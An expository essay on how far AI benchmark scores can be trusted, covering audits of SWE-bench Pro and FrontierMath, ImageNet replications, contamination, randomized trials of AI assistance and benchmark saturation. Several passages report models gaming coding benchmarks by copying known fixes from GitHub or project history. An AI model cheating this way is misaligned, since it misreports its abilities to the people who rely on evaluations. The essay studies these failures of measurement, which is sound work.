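SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, many of which require changes to several files. Each issue comes with an added list of requirements, which should have left fewer hidden demands. The best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit this benchmark as well.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then inspected the code for each one and could run its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation less than six months after making it.

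The auditors again found overly strict tests and vague instructions, but they also found lenient tests and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalog. The instructions ask for a single space, but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions will fail.

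If 30% of the tasks rejected all honest work, the highest possible honest score would be 70%, but the best models had already reached 80.3%. Lenient tests explain part of the difference, since a broken task can still be easy to pass. OpenAI's agents found that 4.1% of the benchmark had tests that were too lenient. Excluding those tasks, the agents' count gives a ceiling of about 77%, which is still below the best scores. Some models must have passed tests that the auditors considered unfair, by guessing, remembering or cheating.

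The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had cheated by copying the correct solution from a project's history. With the replacement test, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

A team from Scale AI and Reflection AI, including one of the original benchmark's authors, later published a repaired version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, about twice OpenAI's estimate. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which needed reliable tests for a different benchmark, had an AI model grade the tests' quality and kept only 461 of the tasks at that stage. The results depend a good deal on what the auditors were looking for:

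| Audit | What it counted | Tasks (of 731) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that would reject some reasonable fix | 258 | 35% |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Tests below 80 out of 100 for quality | 270 | 37% |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks they repaired or removed | 480 | 66% |

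The last figure is high partly because 228 of the repairs were to the grading software or the computing environment. Many of these made the grader run only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole collection, which may not affect the grade. The middle three figures are similar, but those audits may not have identified the same tasks.

Dan and colleagues repaired instructions and, with one exception, did not change the hidden tests. One task asks the model to list the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the instructions led models to report "Sample.app", while the test expected "Sample". The engineers added a sentence telling models to remove the ".app" ending. For each repair of this kind, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to pass the hidden tests with code written from the new instructions. No system had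 solved the Mac task before the repair, and all five that the team tested solved it afterwards.

The team also closed loopholes that had raised scores. One model with internet access had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After the team blocked access, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

On the 642 tasks that remain, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, solves 99.4% and fails four. At least one leading system has solved each task, so none is impossible. These results are strong evidence that faulty tasks had caused many of the earlier failures. They are weaker evidence about how well the models would do on unfamiliar code, because the original fixes were public before the developers trained these models. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the internet during a test can't stop a model from remembering fixes it saw in training.

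### A third of FrontierMath, then 42%

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly secret problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a large whole number, so lucky guesses are rare. The problems are divided into four tiers, and Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics.

Epoch had checked for errors from the start. It had mathematicians review every problem and then had a random sample reviewed again, which turned up errors in Epoch AI's estimate of about 1 in 20 problems. On the original release it put the rate at 7%. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the assumed rate is 10%, which the article calls conservative. By then models had solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once, and the article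 guessed that unlimited further attempts would bring this to at most 70%. It then subtracted the faulty problems:

100% − 70% − 10% = 20%

The remaining 20% were problems that the article considered likely out of reach for the models of the time.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. After people checked the problems, Epoch released version 2 in June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the first three tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%.

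If we replace the 10% with 42%, the subtraction gives −12%. A share of problems can't be negative, so either models had matched the key on some of the faulty problems or the guess of 70% was too high. Either way, we can no longer use the calculation to work out how many sound problems the models couldn't solve.

The old estimates were wrong by much more than sampling error could explain. A second review of a random sample finds only the errors that the second mathematician catches, which may be far fewer than exist. Checking a problem properly may take nearly as long as solving it. Raising the assumed error rate from 7% to 10% allowed for an unlucky sample, but not for reviewers who overlook most of the errors.

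Scores rose across the board on version 2, while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcements on the news site backlist. We would expect this if wrong answer keys lowered every good model's score by about the same amount. The errors therefore mattered little to people who had used FrontierMath to choose the strongest model, but people who had used it to judge how much mathematics was still beyond AI had overestimated the amount. Errors in the coding benchmarks affected rankings more, perhaps because models differ in how well they guess or remember what a hidden test requires.

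### Auditors with a stake in the result

OpenAI has a stake in the benchmarks it audits, because people use them to compare its models with competitors' models. GPT-5.5 in Codex had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro in the Artificial Analysis index, far below its 64 to 84 on the other tests, and a few weeks later OpenAI announced that the benchmark was broken. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, though Epoch revised that benchmark.

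The conflict of interest doesn't make the findings false. Aggarwal and Hu flagged more of SWE-bench Pro than OpenAI's agents did, and the team that repaired the benchmark changed even more of it. Anyone can check the public tasks, such as the one with a pylint test that looks for a function the task never mentions. The conflict matters more when a developer chooses which benchmarks to audit and when. A developer has less reason to look for errors in a test its models do well on, especially errors that inflate the scores.

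Using AI models as auditors brings a different risk. They are good at finding items where the test rejects a capable system's reasonable solution. But if the answer key contains a mistake that the models would also make, their answers will match the key and they won't flag the item. People who check only the flagged items will miss the mistake too.

AI auditors make much larger audits practical. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, and highest in safety and alignment, at 42.2%, where the problems were often in the grading. Safety tests often use another AI model to grade free-form answers, and that grader may be unreliable.

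These rates are rough. Wang and colleagues checked the agent's findings against repairs that the makers of Terminal-Bench 2, another coding benchmark, had made independently. Under strict matching, the agent found 14 of the 21 known faults, and 58% of its findings matched a known fault. Some of the other findings were real faults that the makers had missed. The low rate in mathematics may also mean that the errors are hard to see, because an auditor can spot vague instructions by reading a task but may have to solve a problem to discover that its listed answer is wrong.

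### What a corrected item proves

Correcting an answer key makes sense only if the item has a right answer. A well-posed FrontierMath problem has one, regardless of what the benchmark is for or who uses it. When Epoch replaces a wrong answer with the right one, the key becomes more accurate, and a score under the new key is a better estimate of how many of these problems a model can solve. This is good support for reading scores as approximations, at least item by item.

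Many of the coding repairs instead settled a convention, much as the DARPA organizers did with "SAN-DIEGO". For example, neither "Sample" nor "Sample.app" was the right answer until the engineers wrote one of them into the instructions.

Such a repair can also change what the benchmark measures. Real bug reports are often vague, and part of a programmer's job is to work out what the maintainers would want. A model that receives every requirement in writing no longer has to do this. Still, the old tests measured that skill badly, because even a programmer with good judgment could not infer the exact wording of a warning that other people had agreed on elsewhere.

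A patch can pass correct tests and still be poor software engineering. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of these patches. An audit of the tests would not have revealed this, because it only checks whether the tests grade the stated task correctly.

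## Experiments with new test items and with people

Even when an audit shows that a benchmark grades its items correctly, a model might do worse on new items of the same kind, and people who use the model might get little help from it. Researchers have run experiments to test both possibilities. To test the first, they build a second test that resembles the original as closely as possible and give both to the same models. To test the second, they decide at random when people may use an AI model, then compare the results with and without it.

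### Rebuilding ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning programs to score well on ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark. They checked each new idea against the same test images, so many people suspected that the programs had become good at those images in particular. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, investigated this by collecting 10,000 new images. Like ImageNet's makers, they took photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and hired online workers to pick out the ones that fit each label. They kept to photographs from roughly the same years as the originals.

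All the programs did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best program on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the boom in deep learning, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

On this line, a program that scored 60% on the old test would get about 46.4% on the new one, a loss of 13.6 points. A program that scored 80% would get 68.6%, a loss of 11.4 points.

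To look for the cause, Recht and colleagues split the loss into parts. Let A be a program's accuracy on the old test images and A′ its accuracy on the new ones. Each set of images comes from a much larger pool of possible images, and P and P′ are the program's accuracies over those whole pools. Then

A − A′ = (A − P) + (P − P′) + (P′ − A′)

A − P is mainly how much tuning has inflated the old score. P − P′ is the difference in difficulty between the two pools, and P′ − A′ is the chance variation from sampling the new images.

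With 10,000 images, luck explains only about 1 point. Tuning is also an unlikely explanation. The later programs built on more years of results from the old test, so tuning should have inflated their scores more and made them lose more on the new images, but they lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to the middle term, small differences in data collection that made the new images a little harder. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out tuning that inflated every program's score by the same amount.

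### How much the choice of images matters

Recht and colleagues also built two other versions of the new test from the same collection of photographs. The versions differed in how many of the online workers had to agree that an image fit its label:

| How the images were chosen | Average share of workers who picked an image | Change in average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
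| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most-picked images for each label | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked the labels in all three versions by hand, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points. A program's accuracy on "images like those in ImageNet" therefore has no definite value until someone specifies how to choose the images.

The first version should have been about as hard as the original, since workers picked its images about as often. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explain why it wasn't. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the share who picked it was a noisy estimate. If half of all workers would pick a confusing photograph, there is about a 17% chance that at least seven of ten will, making it look fairly clear. The makers of ImageNet had removed most such photographs,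 but the new collection from Flickr still had plenty. Matching the two sets on these noisy shares therefore let too many confusing photographs into the new test.

Engstrom and colleagues showed the images to 40 workers each. On average, 85.2% of workers picked the original images and 80.7% picked the new ones, so the new images were less clear. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. This is a good reason not to treat a rebuilt test as the truth about the old one, since most of the gap in accuracy between the two came from an error in how the new test's makers had calibrated it.

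### What reusing a test can do to a score

The standard error for a single model doesn't apply when people test thousands of models on the same items and report the best, because some models will get lucky. Suppose researchers choose k models before looking at any scores and test them all on n items. A standard inequality says that the chance of any one score being off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of the k scores is off by that much is then at most k times as large. If we set this equal to 5% and solve for ε, we get

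ε = √(ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n)

With 10,000 items, the bound is about 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. Because it grows with the logarithm of k, the number of models, testing many models does little harm if people choose them all in advance.

The guarantee is much weaker if people choose each model after seeing the earlier scores. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the possible error as √(k/n) times a constant factor, where k is the number of models and n the number of items. For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, √(k/n) is about 32 percentage points.

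A simple example shows how the error arises. Someone who knows nothing about a subject takes a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions by submitting 1,000 sheets of random answers, each of which scores close to 50%. They then reverse all the answers on every sheet that scored below 50%, which raises the average score to about 50.4%. For their final submission, they answer each question the way most of the sheets do. This combines the sheets' small advantages into a score of around 60%. They would still get 50% on new questions, because the extra 10 points come only from using the scores to infer part of the answer key.

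A leaderboard can make this trick much harder. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes an algorithm that publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Someone who submits random sheets would then keep seeing the same number and learn almost nothing. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the method's error as on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k models and n items. With 10,000 items, that is about 12 points for 1,000 models and only about 13 for a million.

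The observed errors are much smaller than the worst case. On ImageNet, tuning could account for at most a few points. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* looks at more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. Competitors could check their progress repeatedly against one set of data, but a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. There was little evidence that competitors had adapted much to the first set. When both sets come from a random split of the same data, this comparison is cleaner than one with a rebuilt ImageNet, because the sets differ in difficulty only by chance.

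One explanation is that researchers rarely behave like the person with the random sheets. They mostly care whether a new model beats the best so far and ignore small differences among the rest, so they act roughly as if the leaderboard followed Blum and Hardt's rule. Another is that the models resemble each other. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. When two models succeed and fail on the same images, testing the second adds little chance of a lucky score. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the usual calculation allows about 257,000 models, all chosen in advance, before the risk of any score being off by more than a percentage point reaches 5%. Accounting for the similarity allows about four times as many.

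These findings concern people who see only scores. They don't cover contaminated models.

### ImageNot and the case for rankings

A faithful copy of a test can't show whether progress on the original depended on its particular contents. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, therefore made a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping its size, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 images in each. The categories don't overlap with ImageNet's, and no person checked the labels. A program chose the images from a huge collection of web pictures by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions. The two datasets differ enough that another program could identify which one an image came from 97% of the time.

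They then took nine influential image-recognition designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, and trained each from scratch on the new dataset. They gave every design the same budget for adjusting its settings, so as not to bias the results toward the ranking they already knew. AlexNet scored about 40%, compared with 57% on ImageNet, and the best design scored about 60%, compared with 85%. But all nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The relative gains also matched, with the best design scoring about one and a half times as high as AlexNet on both datasets.

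Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a benchmark should above all provide robust rankings, and that it may not need accurate labels to do so. To find out whether a new design is better than the old one, researchers only need to know which ranks higher. A test with many wrong labels can still rank them correctly, as long as the errors affect all the designs about equally.

The experiment is strong evidence that researchers would have recognized the same breakthroughs with a very different set of pictures. It is weaker evidence about how designs with similar accuracies rank. Some of the nine designs were so close on ImageNet that chance differences in training could have changed their order, and on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, the margins of error overlapped for many of the best designs. Salaudeen and Hardt also chose the nine partly because they were widely adopted, so a design that did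 well on ImageNet and badly elsewhere would probably have been left out.

Freiesleben and Zezulka reach a similar verdict on ImageNet using their validity framework. They find good support for treating an ImageNet score as a measure of performance on more images of the same kind, though they worry about tuning. They don't think absolute scores carry over to other image benchmarks, because even slight changes to the images can lower scores sharply. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, found that programs trained on ImageNet did much worse on pictures chosen by their captions alone. They think people who choose pictures by looking at them tend to pick stereotypical examples.

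Inferring how well a model recognizes images in general from its ImageNet score has further problems. About 20% of the images have more than one plausible label, but only one counts as correct. To compensate, the main ImageNet competition let programs make five guesses per image. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a program therefore gets full marks if it guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". It gets none if it guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and two objects in the street. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are much stronger evidence of which models are better than of how good the models are. They agree with Salaudeen and Hardt that this is enough for tracking engineering progress.

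It isn't enough for a hospital that wants to know how often a program will miss a tumor, and Salaudeen and Hardt don't claim it is. They discuss benchmarks as tools for advancing research and warn against assuming that their findings apply to benchmarks used to measure what a model can do.

### Fresh arithmetic problems for language models

Language models are harder to rank, because some may have trained on the test and others may not have. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, and kept the new set, GSM1k, private. People wrote the problems without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed.

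The team tried hard to make the new problems as difficult as the originals. Matching difficulty had been the weak point of the new ImageNet test. They matched the number of steps each problem required and the size of the answers, since models struggle with large numbers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. That is too few people to rule out a modest difference, but nothing suggested that the new problems were harder. Two models that predate GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both sets.

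Some models scored as much as 8% lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of those from the French company Mistral scored lower in almost every size and version. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost little or nothing. This suggests that the new problems were not harder, because harder problems would probably have lowered these models' scores too.

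Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had partly memorized GSM8K, so they measured how likely each model was to generate the benchmark's problems word for word. Models more likely to do so tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems, and this likelihood explained about a third of the variation in the losses (r² = 0.36, based on ranks). But even the affected models did not rely on memorization alone. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

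These losses are smaller than the ones on ImageNet, but they are worse for anyone who relies on rankings. Almost every ImageNet program lost a similar amount, so their ranking stayed largely the same. On GSM1k, one model could lose 8% while another lost nothing, so the first would fall behind even if it had led by 5 points on GSM8K.

Annual mathematics competitions provide new items without anyone having to imitate old ones. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on competition problems as soon as the organizers released them, before the problems could enter training data. They found strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, after comparing the models' results with those of human contestants to allow for differences in difficulty between years. The best models still did well on harder competitions from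 2025. As with GSM1k, some models that could solve new problems had inflated scores on the old ones.

### Models that have practiced for the test

Rankings of language models can also change between benchmarks that seem to test the same skill. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), which Hardt co-wrote, compares 61 models on 24 benchmarks. When the researchers tested the models as released, their rankings often differed between benchmarks. The rankings agreed much more closely when, before testing on each benchmark, the researchers gave every model the same extra training on examples from that benchmark.

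A likely reason is that developers train their models differently. One company may have trained its model on thousands of multiple-choice word problems, while another used hardly any. The first model would do better on a benchmark in that format, even if the second could match it after a little similar training. This can happen without contamination, because a developer can train a model on a type of question without including the test itself.

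*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports the same effect with a method that needs no training examples. Before the adjustment, the models ranked quite differently on GSM8K than on MathQA, another set of math word problems. Afterwards the two rankings were much more alike. Rankings that were already similar across two benchmarks stayed similar.

These results partly restore the argument for rankings, but they also show that one of its conditions is equal preparation. In the ImageNot experiment, every model design had the same chance to learn the new categories before the test. Language models usually take a benchmark after whatever training their developers chose, so the ranking reflects both a model's potential and its preparation. Giving all the models the same training before the test separates the two.

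Researchers choosing a model to train further should probably use the ranking made after equal practice. Someone choosing a chatbot will get the model as released, so the preparation it has already had matters. Disagreement between benchmarks is useful to them, because the best model for one kind of question may not be the best for another. Outsiders can't give a model extra training unless its developer allows it, which limits how far this method can replace ordinary benchmarks.

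### Experienced programmers with and without AI

New test items still measure a model working alone. Researchers can run a randomized trial to find out whether the model helps people. If they randomly assign which people use AI, or which tasks they use it on, the groups will be alike on average in every other respect. A difference in results beyond what chance would produce is then probably due to the AI.

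METR (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 programmers who had contributed to large software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025.

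Benchmark results suggested that AI would help a lot. Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve more than 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which also consists of bugs in real projects. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

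The two results are compatible. SWE-bench Verified counts how many patches pass a set of tests, but doesn't compare the time a model takes with the time an expert would need. These programmers already knew their projects well and could do many of the tasks quickly. When they used AI, they had to write instructions, wait for the output and check it, and they accepted less than half of the code it generated. Their projects also had high standards for documentation and style that a test suite doesn't cover.

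The trial had only 16 programmers, all experts on the code they worked on, so it can't show that AI slows down programmers in general or what effect newer models have. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and described the follow-up's problems in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). For programmers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

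Both intervals include zero, but that is weak evidence that AI had no effect, because the follow-up no longer had a fair sample of tasks. Many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. If the missing tasks were the ones where AI helps most, the estimates are too low. METR thinks AI probably sped up programmers more by early 2026 than a year before, but doesn't consider these numbers reliable enough to estimate by how much.

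### Members of the public with medical questions

A trial at the University of Oxford came closer to directly comparing a model alone with people using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Each person had to decide what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

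Language models were already getting nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. The three models, when given the full descriptions directly, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's.

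Much of the models' knowledge was therefore lost in the conversations. People often left out important symptoms, and they didn't always pick out the right condition when a model mentioned it along with several wrong ones. An exam question supplies all the relevant facts and asks for one answer, so it doesn't test whether a model can get the facts from a worried person or give clear advice. Tests with simulated patients, played by another language model, didn't predict these failures either.

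With around 300 people in each group, the trial would very probably have detected a large benefit. It found none with these three models, but that doesn't show that no chatbot could help. All three were on the market by 2024, and later models may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining somebody else's symptoms, and a person who is really in pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to. The control group had other sources of information, so the result doesn't show that the chatbots were worse than no help at all.

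### Novices in a biology laboratory

Whether AI helps people matters most where the help could be dangerous. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 benchmark about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. Such scores raised the concern that a beginner with a chatbot could do work that used to require years of training.

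*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial with 153 novices, who worked in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%).

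With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The tasks were so hard for both groups that the completion rate is weak evidence about how much AI helped.

The separate tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at them. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five. In the cell-growing task, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though chance could explain the difference. An analysis combining the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. The AI group also tended to get further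 through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

The results are evidence against the most alarming interpretation of the benchmark, that most beginners with a chatbot would succeed. Someone can know the right answer to a laboratory question and still lack steady hands or the experience to notice that their cells look unhealthy. But the models date from mid-2025, and both models and people's skill at using them have changed since. Deciding whether a model has reached a biological risk threshold requires evidence that rules out a large benefit, and an interval that extends to 2.62 doesn't rule one out.

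## Records of benchmarks wearing out and being replaced

Developers have already replaced most of the models in these trials. Benchmarks also go out of date, often within a year or two, because the best models start getting nearly every item right. Somebody then publishes a harder version, but it isn't always clear that the old one had worn out, or how the new scores relate to the earlier ones.

### Which benchmarks saturate

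*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text benchmarks, taken mainly from developers' reports and highly cited papers. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are close together but far from that ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated. For example, if five models all score around 10%, they may lack the same ability or the test may be faulty, and a new kind of model could still score clearly higher. The definition of saturation does not use human performance, because models can exceed the human level and still differ from one another.

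By their measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. They then compared benchmarks with different designs:

| Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Hidden test items (4) and public ones (56) | No meaningful difference |
| Closed answers such as multiple choice (28) and open-ended ones (31) | No meaningful difference |
| Items built from templates (14) and others (46) | No significant difference |
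| English-only (44) and multilingual (16) | English-only more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
| Crowdsourced and expert-written | Crowdsourced more saturated, but older |
| Documented faults (40) and none (20) | Faulty ones more saturated, but about 21 months older |

Age alone could produce the differences in the last three rows, because developers have had longer to improve on older benchmarks. English-only benchmarks, for example, might be more saturated just because researchers made them earlier. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that multilingual benchmarks have no clear advantage once age is considered. They think expert-written benchmarks do have one, because these were less saturated than others of similar age. They name ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as still unsaturated after long exposure, but the best models now score above 97% on its first version.

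The finding about hidden test items is weak because a comparison with only four private benchmarks could miss a large effect. The evidence on age is also mixed. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Age had a more consistent effect in a model that considered all the properties together. The raw trend may be weak partly because a benchmark from a developer's report had to appear in at least five reports to be included, which could easily exclude old benchmarks that developers had dropped because they were saturated.

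### Four hundred items counted as twenty

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth-best and m the effective number of items, then

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

When the gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. An index from 0.7 to 0.9 is labeled "high", and one from 0.01 to 0.3 "low".

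The default for m is the square root of the actual number of items. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%. Then m is 20, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points, and R is 4/9.5, or about 0.42. The index is 0.84, so saturation is "high". If we use all 400 items instead, with the same models and answers, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, R rises to 1.89 and the index drops to 0.03, which is "low".

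Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of the item count because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full counts, the largest benchmarks would have almost no uncertainty and would hardly ever count as saturated. But the square root reduces the count drastically. It would cut DROP's 9,622 questions to 98, whereas the tripled standard error that Miller found for DROP, where many questions share a passage, is equivalent to cutting them to about 1,000 independent ones.

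When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of items, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Claims that one benchmark is more saturated than another are therefore more reliable than the count of 29. A benchmark's category also depends on where the cutoffs are set. With the full 400 items, the example has "low" saturation, even though the gap between its top models falls just short of statistical significance, which requires an R of 1.96.

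The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score in place of the ceiling. If the best model scored 12% and the fifth-best 8%, the index would again be 0.84. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low. They also report that larger benchmarks tend to be less saturated, but this follows at least partly from the formula, because more items reduce uncertainty and so lower the index.

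### What changed between versions of ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

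ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles, which more often combine several rules. People with no training could still solve all of them. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, according to ARC Prize. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes both versions as measuring "passive fluid intelligence", so the second version changed the difficulty more than the ability being measured.

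ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, changed the construct as well. It consists of simple games with no instructions. A player has to try things out, discover how the game works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the scoring also changed. Earlier versions counted solved puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 gives each level a score of

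(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean that a model solved a level clumsily or that it didn't solve it at all.

The score also depends on which person the model is compared with. According to The Decoder, that person was the second-best of ten first-time players. When ARC Prize compared a later model with people, it used the median player among those who finished the level. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player took 20, a model that took 20 would score 25% by the first standard and 100% by the second.

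When ARC-AGI-3 launched, none of the leading models scored above 1%. Alberto's commentary from that summer, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both older versions of the test but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The older versions no longer showed what the model couldn't do.

### Two scores on one day

The 7.8% score partly reflected the test harness. ARC Prize tested all models through the same minimal interface, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running the model with its reasoning kept between moves and with "compaction", which summarizes old parts of a long conversation instead of cutting them off. The model then scored 38.3%. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but the title says "tripled", so the two scores may not cover the same games.

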